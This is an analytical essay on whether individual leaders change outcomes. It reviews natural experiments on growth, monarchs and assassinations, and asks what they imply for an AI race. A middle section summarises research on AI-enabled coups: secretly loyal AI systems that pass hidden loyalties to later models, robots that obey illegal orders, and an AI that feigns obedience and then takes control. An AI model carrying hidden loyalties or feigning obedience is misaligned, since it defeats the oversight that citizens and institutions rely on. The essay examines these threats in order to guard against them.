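Robert Jervis, who spent much of his career studying how leaders misread one another, was cautious about how much they matter. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo summarise his argument from *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (Jervis, 2013) in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, a roundtable introduced by Gavin. Jervis reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that we cannot clearly infer that their personal differences explained much of the course of US foreign policy. He warned that even careful comparisons and counterfactuals can mislead.

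The Iraq War shows how hard it is to tell whether a leader decided an outcome. Many people think the United States would not have invaded in 2003 if Al Gore had won the 2000 election. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* says that Gore would probably have fought in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. But the scholar Frank Harvey argues that the same pressures would in all probability have led Gore to invade too, according to *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a review of his work. If Harvey is right, people have been blaming George W. Bush personally for an invasion that his situation produced.

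Elizabeth Saunders, who studies presidents and war, replied to Harvey on the blog Duck of Minerva that he had neglected what kind of war Gore would have considered, which could also have affected whether Gore fought at all. The same problem arises with the imagined slowdown. Two presidents might both accept it, but they would be making different decisions if one insisted on inspections and the other relied on an informal promise.

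Jervis's work contains several ways to test for a leader effect, the most obvious of which is to compare people who faced the same situation. Winston Churchill warned about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. So two British politicians could read the same threat differently, although Churchill was out of government for most of those years and did not have to act on his views.

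Comparing a leader with a successor is harder, because the situation changes too. Lyndon Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965, and people still argue about whether John F. Kennedy would have done so. But South Vietnam's position had become much worse between Kennedy's death in 1963 and Johnson's decision.

Researchers can also compare a leader's policies at different times in office. Jervis (2017), in *President Trump and IR Theory*, noted that Bush's foreign policy changed more between his first four or five years and the rest of his second term than it did between those later years and Barack Obama's presidency. This suggests that circumstances shaped policy more than the choice of president did, though leaders can also learn from their mistakes.

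The best test is a leader whose views are far from the usual range. If even that leader follows the old policy, the constraints must be strong. Jervis thought Trump's first election came close to such an experiment. He added that Trump might hold some of his views only weakly, in which case continuity would be weak evidence of constraints.

Jervis (2021), in *The Trump Experiment Revisited*, treated Trump's presidency as a test of what an unusual president could do, and judged the results mixed. Trump imposed tariffs that most organised business interests opposed, restricted immigration, and left the Iran nuclear agreement despite strong pressure from European allies. But he stayed in NATO, did not improve relations with Russia, and gained little from meeting North Korea's leader. American policy towards China became much more hostile, but Jervis didn't count this as part of the test because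 the Pentagon and many Democrats wanted it too.

Even the tariffs don't clearly show Trump's own influence, because many voters wanted protection from foreign competition. Russia policy is a better test. Jervis thought Trump's wish for friendlier relations with Russia had probably cost him votes, so a change in that policy would have been easier to attribute to Trump himself.

The changes came mostly where Trump cared about the issue, had appointed people who agreed with him, and could get what he wanted by signing a document or declining to act. For example, he weakened the World Trade Organization by refusing to approve appointments to its dispute panels.

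This pattern suggests that a president who opposes an AI slowdown has more personal influence over whether it happens than one who wants it. A president can refuse an offer without anyone's help, and can probably leave an existing deal with an announcement. Carrying out a deal would take inspectors, money and cooperative companies for as long as it lasted, as well as a willing government in Beijing. But advisers can sometimes prevent a withdrawal. John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser at the time, says he and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had to work together to talk Trump out of leaving NATO.

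### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters of the two views disagree about facts as well as theory. Five questions divide them, and each side expects different answers:

| Question | What structuralists expect | What believers in leader effects expect |
|---|---|---|
| Does replacing a leader change outcomes? | Little changes after a leader's sudden death | Policies and results shift, especially where one person held most of the power |
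| Does this hold for war and weapons? | States facing similar threats fight and arm in similar ways | Leaders' beliefs and experiences help to predict who fights and who builds weapons |
| What happens when a leader becomes ill or dies in office? | Institutions carry on, and policy stays close to its course | Decisions stall, become worse or pass to someone with different aims |
| Who controls the information? | Any leader would learn much the same facts | Leaders choose different advisers and hear different things |
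| How many AI decisions were personal? | Agencies, parties and companies wanted most of them already | Leaders made important ones against advice, or reversed them on their own |

How much a leader matters could depend on the outcome in question. A leader might have a large effect on whether a crisis becomes a war and almost none on which country has the best chips. If a few advisers control what a leader hears, then individuals matter a great deal, but the most important ones may be those advisers, whom nobody elected or promoted to lead the country.

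## The case that advanced AI will enlarge a leader's power

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their decisions. A general can refuse an order, a civil servant can delay it, and workers can strike. If obedient AI systems take over these jobs, the choice of leader could matter much more.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well.

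The same dependence limits presidents in their everyday work. No president can supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees, so officials misread, delay or quietly resist many instructions. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that this practical limit has restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

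### How obedience could increase the leader effect

Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if ten officials all comply, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent.

If one president has a 10 per cent chance of giving such an order and another has a 1 per cent chance, the leader effect on the chance that the order succeeds is about one percentage point with ten human officials. With two officials, the effect for the same presidents is about six points.

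These numbers are invented, and real officials influence one another, so one refusal can encourage more. If the eight replacements were instead copies of an AI system that reliably refused illegal orders, the order would almost always fail. How developers train AI systems therefore matters at least as much as how many people the systems replace.

Obedient AI could also help with cautious policies. It could do some of the inspection and administration that an AI slowdown would need, though it couldn't make China cooperate.

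### Three routes to power

Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. It describes three ways in which one person could use such systems to seize a country:

| Route | What a head of state could do | What a company chief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty: AI workers openly obey one person | Insist that military and government systems follow the president's orders | Replace employees with AI systems that obey the chief |
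| Secret loyalty: AI systems seem to serve an institution but secretly obey one person | Have officials insert it, though a president would rarely need to | Order the company's AI workers to build it into future systems |
| Exclusive access: a few people have much better AI than everyone else | Demand it on grounds of national security | Keep the best systems inside the company and limit who can use them |

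The easiest way for a head of state to gain power through AI is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that are loyal to one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival leads the armed forces to replace soldiers with robots. The president insists that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

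In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson said that AI systems loyal to a president could be enough for a coup by themselves. The president might never need to shoot anyone, because he could ignore courts and legislators a little more each year, knowing that robots would clear the streets if people protested. Davidson was less sure that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal systems already in place. He thought a president would mainly use that access to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government.

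A company chief has no army, so secrecy matters more. The chief could order the company's AI workers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to the next. Eventually the armed forces might buy weapons that obeyed the chief.

Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to use their weapons, but autonomous weapons would remove that need. Several companies would also have had to conspire, whereas a single dominant AI company would not need the help of others.

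*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that a ruler could rely on any of these systems. It argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because AI lacks the emotions that motivate people and make them fear punishment. Authoritarian rulers could end up with AI they can't control and a growing number of unemployed, angry citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that such a ruler would stay in control, but less so that he could take power. Davidson thinks a president could complete a coup with AI that only seemed obedient, and then lose control to it.

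### What a president could do with existing AI

Robot armies are still hypothetical, but Rozenshtein thinks a president could gain a great deal of power from the AI available in 2025 or soon afterwards. Automated surveillance could let agencies enforce laws they now mostly ignore for lack of staff. The government could send each citizen personalised propaganda. Officials could also train a model on the president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every agency's work against his preferences, including on subjects he had never thought about.

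A small version of this has already happened. In 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential, based on their lists of weekly accomplishments. Rozenshtein warns that the same methods could detect dissent.

AI officials would also remove some of the ways the public learns about abuses. Americans found out about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI officials to keep such secrets unless designed to do otherwise. Human officials may also refuse an illegal order because a later president could prosecute them, a threat that would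 not deter an AI system.

These are forecasts, however. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledged in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, and that governments are slow to adopt software. The effects would not be limited to one kind of state. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices, found the same features, including centralised data and weak oversight, under different political regimes. Many of the systems did not depend on advanced AI.

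### Safeguards and their first test in court

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Under its proposals, independent auditors would look for them, and security measures would apply even to a company's chief executive. Several companies would supply military AI, and no one person would control enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers require it, because nobody would be able to check that project's work.

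They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, but they think some would be hard to remove alone, such as the conditions in a company's contract with the government. They also expect that some leaders would seize power only if it looked easy, so even imperfect obstacles would help.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested how well a company can enforce conditions on the use of its AI. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars. Trump banned its products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

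The courts have divided over the government's response. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding that it was unlawful retaliation and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The judge also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that AI with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

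The administration did not get Anthropic to remove its restrictions, which supports Forethought's point about contracts. But *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another company. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control the armed forces through hidden loyalties, but it also lets a president look for the supplier with the fewest objections. A company's restrictions are therefore a weak safeguard unless its competitors adopt them too or the law requires them.

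It is hard to say how much of this was due to Trump personally. Another president might have ended the contract without trying to punish the company. Defense News called the designation unprecedented, but no earlier president had faced quite the same dispute.

### If the leader is malevolent

Forethought's argument doesn't require a cruel leader, only one who wants power and sees a chance to take it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider what could happen if that leader were much worse than most people. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

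- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating and deceiving people for personal gain, with little concern for morality.
- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- **Sadism:** taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Most people have mild versions of some of these traits. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people with a very high level of at least some of them. They suspect that such people reach power more often because they want it more and are more willing to lie and manipulate to get it. The most dangerous can control their impulses and hide these traits, so a party that watches its officials for decades might still promote one.

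The harm a leader does could outlast them. Althaus and Baumann suggest, with many reservations, that without Stalin and Mao, China would have been less likely to become communist, and an AI arms race with the United States might now be less likely. They expect malevolent leaders to ignore more warnings about unsafe AI than other leaders would, and to prefer threats to bargaining. Advanced AI could also help a dictator stay in power far longer than any past dictator.

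Althaus and Baumann acknowledge serious weaknesses in their evidence. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain atrocities better than a leader's personality does. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and miss them in leaders who did good. However, Althaus and Baumann also point to autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who inherited a repressive system but used his power much less brutally than Stalin had.

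Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) later combined 16 samples covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 per cent of the general population have psychopathy. The estimate was 12.9 per cent for samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. When researchers used a stricter clinical checklist, the estimate for the general population was only 1.2 per cent, but that checklist gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, so it could miss people with successful careers.

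Maier and colleagues (2022) asked candidates for German state parliaments six questions about their general tendency to pursue their own interests at other people's expense. On a scale from 1 to 5, the candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in another study. But students are a poor comparison group for politicians, and both groups rated themselves, so the most selfish people had the most reason to answer dishonestly.

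Althaus and Baumann want measures that a clever liar couldn't cheat, perhaps including assessments by former colleagues. Nobody has yet developed a reliable one, so governments can't screen candidates for high office this way. Voters can't diagnose a leader from speeches either.

The uncertainty also complicates Forethought's advice to spread access to powerful AI more widely. Suppose five people control the most powerful systems. If each has a 4.5 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least one is malevolent is about 21 per cent. If each has a 12.9 per cent chance, that figure rises to about 50 per cent. Sharing control makes it more likely that a malevolent person has some of it, but gives the others a chance to stop that person.

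### Whether leaders would get this control

Officials and officers would have to help install the systems that replaced them, and many would have good reasons to refuse. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious, but thinks fear of a rival could push them to hurry. A president who wanted obedient robots could argue that China was already building them. The AI race could therefore help a leader escape the constraints that make leaders alike, even though structuralists think the race makes leaders interchangeable.

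Xi Jinping has another reason to want AI officials, since many of his human officials only pretend to comply. But local officials would still supply much of the data the AI used. If they sent a central AI system the same flattering numbers they now send their superiors, Xi might have more authority over local government without knowing much more about what was happening there.

Company chiefs could gain power at a leader's expense. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). A company, rather than the president, therefore decided who could use the most capable system. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* connects the model to Forethought's warning that someone with much better hacking tools could take over autonomous weapons.

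That exclusivity was partly temporary. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Outsiders gained most of the model's abilities within about two months, but not unrestricted use of the most dangerous ones. If AI progress sped up sharply, a two-month lead could be a much bigger advantage.

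A president could try to take control from the companies by creating a national project, but the person running it could become a threat. In another Forethought scenario, the project's director makes its AI secretly loyal to himself and uses the army's robots to overthrow the president. A Chinese leader who already directs AI companies through the party would face a similar risk from whoever ran the systems for him.

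Very fast events could leave any leader with less to decide. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI system probing the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack under rules that officials approved earlier, and disrupts the foreign country's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the exchange at 3:51, and the president learns of it at breakfast.

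Rozenshtein uses this example to show how AI strengthens the presidency, because Congress and the courts would have no time to intervene. But the president would have no time to intervene either. Byman and Pollack's argument that rapid change favours individual leaders holds only when events are slow enough for a person to respond. The important choice in the example was approving the rules for a counterattack, and a previous president might have made it.

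## What natural experiments show about changing the leader

If structural forces determine what happens, little should change when a leader dies suddenly. Economists have tested this mainly with economic growth, because most countries have measured it for decades. Growth is a demanding test, since a leader could easily change a tax or a treaty without visibly affecting the whole economy.

### Why a leader's record misleads

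The American economy grew by more than 6 per cent a year during Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other post-war president. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) use his record to ask how much credit leaders deserve for what happens while they are in office. A leader may take office just as a boom begins, and growth varies so much from year to year that some leaders will have excellent records by luck.

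Berry and Fowler showed how misleading records can be by giving the mayors of large American cities imaginary terms of office. They shuffled the order in which each city's mayors served but kept the length of each mayor's term. On average, the imaginary terms "explained" 61 per cent of the variation in employment growth, the same share as the real terms.

Growth also affects who stays in office. Voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer in fast-growing countries. A long-serving leader may therefore have a good record because growth kept that leader in power, even if the leader did nothing to cause it.

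### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for changes of leader that the economy could not have caused. They found 105 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They left out the 28 assassinations because a crisis can provoke one, though they later studied assassination attempts. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident, 57 of which had enough data on economic growth before and after the death to analyze. Heart disease was the most common cause. Growth in the previous year did not predict when a leader would die.

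For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death. The average change was only −0.1 percentage points, but growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one does, so the changes could cancel out even if every leader mattered. They therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction.

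Growth differs from one five-year period to the next even when the leader stays the same. If a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of *T* years has a variance of 2σ²/*T*. Jones and Olken squared the change in growth after each death, *D*, divided it by that normal variance, and averaged the results over all *Z* deaths:

*J* = (1/*Z*) × Σ [*D*² ÷ (2σ²/*T*)]

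If leaders don't matter, *J* should be about 1. Take a country where σ is 6 points and *T* is five years. The normal variance is 14.4, so a typical change is about 3.8 points. A change of 3.8 points after a death adds 1 to the sum, and a change twice as large adds 4. (The full calculation also allows for one year's growth affecting the next.)

Jones and Olken found a *J* of 1.31. If leaders made no difference, a value that high would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. In a second test, which ranked each change against other changes in the same country, the probability was 2 per cent. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared.

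They then converted *J* into an effect on growth. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth is σ × √((*J* − 1)/*T*). With σ at 6 points, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true figure is higher.

If leaders' effects follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, two leaders picked at random differ on average by slightly more than it, about 1.7 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, the better one would leave the economy about 18 per cent larger than the other would.

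In one of the most dramatic cases, China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died in 1976. Illness determined when Mao left power, but Deng Xiaoping still had to win the struggle to succeed him, and the failures of Mao's policies may have helped Deng win.

A sudden death can also disrupt a government no matter who takes over, and that disruption could look like a leader effect in the test. Jones and Olken repeated the test after skipping another one or two years, and *J* stayed close to 1.3, so brief disruption can't explain the whole result.

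### Shuffling the order of leaders

Berry and Fowler wanted a test that used every leader, including those who lost elections or retired. They explain it with two leaders and three periods. Leader A serves for the first two and leader B for the third. In this version, the growth figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Share of variation explained (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 4% | 4% | 1% | |
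| Leaders' averages, real order | A: 4% | A: 4% | B: 1% | 1.00 |
| Leaders' averages, shuffled order | B: 4% | A: 2.5% | A: 2.5% | 0.25 |

In the real order, each leader's average matches every year of that leader's term, but in the shuffled order, A's imaginary term combines a good year with a bad one, so A's average matches neither. If A and B were equally good, the real order would be no more likely than the shuffled one to give the better fit.

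The test is useful only with many countries and many shuffles, because with one country and two possible orders, the real order would fit better half the time by luck. The leaders must also have served for different lengths of time. If A and B had each served two years out of four, swapping them would change only the name attached to each period, so *r*² would stay the same.

The shuffling keeps each leader's term in one block, so a boom that lasts several years raises *r*² about as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. The boom therefore doesn't count as evidence of good leadership.

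Berry and Fowler applied this method to 153 countries between 1876 and 2010. The real order of leaders gave an *r*² of 0.275, against an average of 0.244 for the shuffled orders, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles gave a higher value than the real order. They used simulations to convert the gap into an effect size, and estimated that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in economic growth within countries. They calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken had found.

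The 24 per cent is easy to misread as a share of the variance, which is the standard deviation squared and the usual statistical measure of shares of variation. Berry and Fowler treat it as a ratio of standard deviations, multiplying it by the standard deviation of growth, 6 points, to get 1.5 points. An effect of that size accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in growth from year to year. If leaders accounted for 24 per cent of the variance, a standard deviation of leadership would be worth 2.9 points.

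This test has a different weakness from the one based on deaths. If growth affects who stays in office, the real order of leaders could fit better even when leaders have no effect. Berry and Fowler simulated this using the actual link between growth and turnover, and the test still produced false positives only about 5 per cent of the time, as it should. Disruption after a change of leader would, if anything, make the test less likely to detect real effects.

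### Monarchs and their parents' marriages

Hereditary monarchy comes closer to choosing the successor by chance, because heirs take the throne regardless of their ability to rule. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs from 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They relied on grades of the monarchs' mental ability that the biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913.

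Historians may think a king clever because his country prospered, so comparing these grades with how well each state did would not show whether the king's ability made the difference. The study therefore used inbreeding, as something that changed a ruler's ability but had no other connection with the state's success. Royal families often married relatives, and nobody knew at the time that this could harm their children's mental abilities.

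Geneticists measure inbreeding by the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. This probability is 6.25 per cent for a child of first cousins and 25 per cent for a child of siblings. For Carlos II of Spain, it was just over 25 per cent. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for half of that, and marriages between relatives in earlier generations account for the rest. He did not talk until he was four, and Spain declined during his reign. Carlos III, at 3.9 per cent, was one of the most successful rulers of his generation.

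Ottinger and Voigtländer had family trees for 238 of the monarchs. Among those for whom they could also measure territory, an increase of one standard deviation in inbreeding lowered ability by about 0.29 standard deviations and reduced territory by 4.7 per cent over a reign. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, then an increase of one standard deviation in ability expanded territory by about 16 per cent (4.7 divided by 0.29). The same increase in ability also raised the urban population by 14 per cent and a broad score for the state's performance by 0.8 standard deviations.

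The method would fail if royal families married relatives more often when their states were already in trouble. To check, Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, and the results were similar. Woods's grades are weaker evidence because he judged both the rulers and the states. But he believed that marriages among royal families produced better rulers, so his bias should have hidden the effect. Inbreeding and territory were also still linked, and those measures didn't depend on his opinions.

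### How constraints shrink leader effects

All three studies found that leaders matter much less when other people can stop them:

| Study | Few constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | 2.1 points of annual growth per standard deviation (29 autocrats) | No detectable effect (22 democratic leaders) |
| Berry and Fowler | About 2 points in countries that were always autocracies (*p* = 0.053) | Little evidence of an effect in countries that were always democracies (*p* = 0.506) |
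| Ottinger and Voigtländer | A strong effect of ability on territory and urban population | Almost no effect |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if leaders made no difference. For democracies it is about a half, so the real order of leaders fitted growth no better than a typical random reordering. Berry and Fowler also found strong evidence of leader effects in the 89 countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy (*p* = 0.006).

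Before 1600, an able English monarch helped the state about as much as an able monarch in France or Spain. For the period after 1600, when Parliament was growing stronger, Ottinger and Voigtländer found no link between a monarch's ability and how well England did.

Institutions could have this effect by stopping leaders from doing what they want, or by choosing leaders who are much alike, as in Mukunda's theory of filtration. Berry and Fowler's results for democracies fit either explanation. The monarchs are more informative because both constrained and unconstrained monarchs inherited their thrones. Parliaments had mostly not filtered the constrained monarchs, so limits on their power more likely explain why their ability stopped mattering.

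Jones and Olken also found differences among autocrats, with strong effects for nine who ruled without political parties and none for fifteen who ruled with them. These groups are small, but the result is a reason not to assume that every autocrat has the same freedom. Even a ruling party may not restrain its leader, as Mao's did not prevent the Cultural Revolution. Xi Jinping rules through one of the largest parties in the world, but he resembles the second group only if that party can still restrain him, and he has expelled many of the people who would have to do it.

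### Knowing which leaders matter

Researchers can detect leader effects, but they have trouble identifying the best and worst leaders. In *Leader value added*, Easterly and Pennings (2025) tried to do this and found that few leaders clearly stood out from luck. Autocrats were not much more likely to stand out than democratic leaders. In a 2020 version of the paper, they could identify only 44 of 646 leaders as good or bad for growth.

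They adapted a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They adjusted each leader's growth record for growth in the same region at the same time, and for growth under the country's other leaders. Then they shrank the result towards zero to allow for luck. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, the share of the record that belongs to the leader is

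*L*² ÷ (*L*² + *N*²/*T*)

where *L* is the standard deviation of leaders' effects, *N* is the standard deviation of yearly luck, and *T* is the number of years in office. The first two rows below come from the 2020 version, and the other two apply its formulas to a leader who served for six years:

| | Autocracies and countries in transition | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of leaders' effects | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |
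| Standard deviation of yearly luck | 5.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Share of the record that belongs to the leader | 30% | 49% |
| Extra annual growth needed to stand out from luck | 7.3 points | 3.0 points |

Autocrats differ more than democratic leaders in how they affect growth, but growth in their countries also varies much more by luck, which hides those differences. An autocrat who adds 2.7 percentage points a year to growth, more than about 98 per cent of autocrats do, has only about a 1 per cent chance of standing out after six years. An equally exceptional democratic leader adds less, about 2.1 points, but has about a 20 per cent chance.

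Easterly and Pennings can be right without contradicting the other studies, because they tried to identify which individual leaders made a difference, while Jones and Olken, like Berry and Fowler, tested whether leaders as a group did. Suppose some of the dice in a large box are loaded. If you roll every die six times, the totals will vary more than they would with fair dice, so you can tell that some are loaded. But six rolls are rarely enough to tell you which ones.

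A leader's reputation is a poor guide to their effect on growth. Deng did not make the list of 44, because growth in China was very erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were among the 18 worst, in part because Europe was growing faster at the time. In a study of benevolent dictators, Rizio and Skali (2020) similarly found that autocrats with above-average growth were only about as common as chance would predict.

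Easterly and Pennings also simulated leaders whose true effects they knew. Their typical error was 3.2 points when they judged each leader by average growth in office, compared with 1.5 points when they assumed that every leader was the same. Their own method, the best available, reduced the error to 1.3 points, which was only slightly better than ignoring the leaders' records.

### Do democratic leaders affect growth?

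The studies disagree about democracies. Easterly and Pennings estimated that leaders' effects varied nearly as much there as in autocracies, and the difference was within the margin of error. Neither Jones and Olken nor Berry and Fowler found an effect in democracies.

If Easterly and Pennings's figures for democracies were right, Jones and Olken should have found a *J* of about 1.8 for democratic leaders, but they found 1.0. One possible reason is that when a democratic leader dies in office, the successor is usually a colleague from the same party, who may govern similarly. Another is that Jones and Olken counted as democracies many countries that didn't meet Easterly and Pennings's stricter definition, and growth in those countries may have been more erratic. The sample was also small, with 22 deaths.

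Adding more leaders' deaths to the sample would help, but only to a limited extent. If luck matters as much as Easterly and Pennings estimate, and leaders and their successors are no more alike than any two leaders, about 35 deaths in democracies would give a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of one point. Researchers could probably find that many by including earlier and later decades. For the same chance of detecting an effect of half a point, they would need about 400, and Jones and Olken found only 57 usable deaths under any kind of government in 55 years.

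Close elections could provide many more cases. Their winners are decided almost by chance, so researchers can compare countries where one kind of candidate narrowly won with countries where that kind narrowly lost. *Economic Leadership and Growth* (Brown, 2017) used this approach and found that economies grew faster under leaders who had studied economics. But researchers could test many traits besides education, and some will appear to matter by chance.

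A general election changes the party in power as well as the person. To separate the two effects, researchers would need many close contests within parties, such as primaries and leadership votes, whose winners went on to govern. They would also have to agree on one definition of democracy and use the same growth data. If growth varied no more under the narrow winners than it would by chance, the case for leader effects on growth in democracies would be weak.

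Even that would not settle whether democratic leaders affect things they control more directly. Berry and Fowler found no evidence that American governors affected income or employment, but they did find that governors affected property crime and how much federal aid their states received. These effects barely changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans.

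### What carries over to an AI race

The finding about constraints is the most useful for thinking about AI because it appears in studies of very different periods and outcomes. It suggests that replacing China's leader would usually change more than replacing America's. But constraints vary by decision. A US president has much more control over chip exports than over economic growth, which depends on millions of people, so the weak results for democracies don't show that presidents have little effect on export controls.

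Natural experiments show even less about particular presidents. Franklin Roosevelt died before Jones and Olken's growth data begin, and they excluded assassinations such as John F. Kennedy's, so their test includes no US president.

Growth over several years also reflects many decisions, whereas the outcome of an AI race may depend on a few. Suppose two leaders would make the same choice in 99 cases out of 100, but disagree on whether to bomb a rival's data centres. That one difference could matter more than everything else they do, yet a study of five-year growth averages could miss it.

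The averages could also exaggerate what a leader can do in a race. Over five years, a new leader can replace officials, change laws and wait for the results. If the critical stage of AI development lasts only a few months, a new leader will have to work mostly with the officials, companies and plans already in place. Jones and Olken excluded the year in which power changed hands, but the race might be decided within that year.

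The rivalry in the study of monarchs is more like a race, because states often gained territory at a rival's expense. Ottinger and Voigtländer also compared rulers who reigned at the same time in different states. When one ruler was more capable by one standard deviation, that ruler's territory grew by about 13 to 17 percentage points more. This supports the idea that leaders can affect which state comes out ahead, at least when nobody constrains them.

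But leaders differ in more than ability. None of the four studies measured enmity towards a rival, which increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. And while more growth is usually better, more speed in an AI race may reduce safety.

Good leaders are just as hard to identify in an AI race. Rapid AI progress during Trump's or Xi's time in office is very weak evidence that either man caused it. States have competed over AI for only a few years, and companies in both countries were already investing heavily when these leaders took office. It makes more sense to examine particular decisions and ask who else would have made them.

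The same caution applies to the heads of AI companies. Berry and Fowler tested nine measures of the behaviour and performance of large American firms, and found a statistically significant effect of chief executives on only one, the amount of cash a firm held. Filtration may explain this. If so, the result might not hold for a young AI company whose founder is still in charge.

Economic growth is a worse proxy for war than for any other outcome. Jones and Olken looked for changes in armed conflict after leaders died and found nothing unusual. But wars are rare, and Jones and Olken warned that their sample might be too small to detect an effect. To find out whether leaders affect war, researchers have to study the decisions to fight and the people who made them.

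## Leaders, war and nuclear weapons programmes

Assassination attempts help researchers test whether leaders affect war, because whether an attempt succeeds has little to do with a country's politics. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he left to catch a train.

Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main tests used the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used some other weapon. Attempts don't happen at random (war more than doubles the chance of one), so Jones and Olken compared countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived an attack, and treated whether the leader survived as luck. Of eight features they checked, including democracy,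 recent wars and the leader's age, only population differed significantly between the two groups.

Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an attack killed an autocrat than after one failed. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to a country's institutions. This fits the finding from research on economic growth that leaders matter most where few people can stop them.

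The results on war are much less clear:

| Situation before the attack | Difference when the leader died | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| No war | No detectable effect on whether one began | – |
| Smaller conflict (25 to 999 battle deaths a year, since 1946) | 33 points more likely to intensify | 5% or 13%, depending on the test |
| Major war (over 1,000 battle deaths) | 25 points less likely to continue | 8% or 13%, depending on the test |

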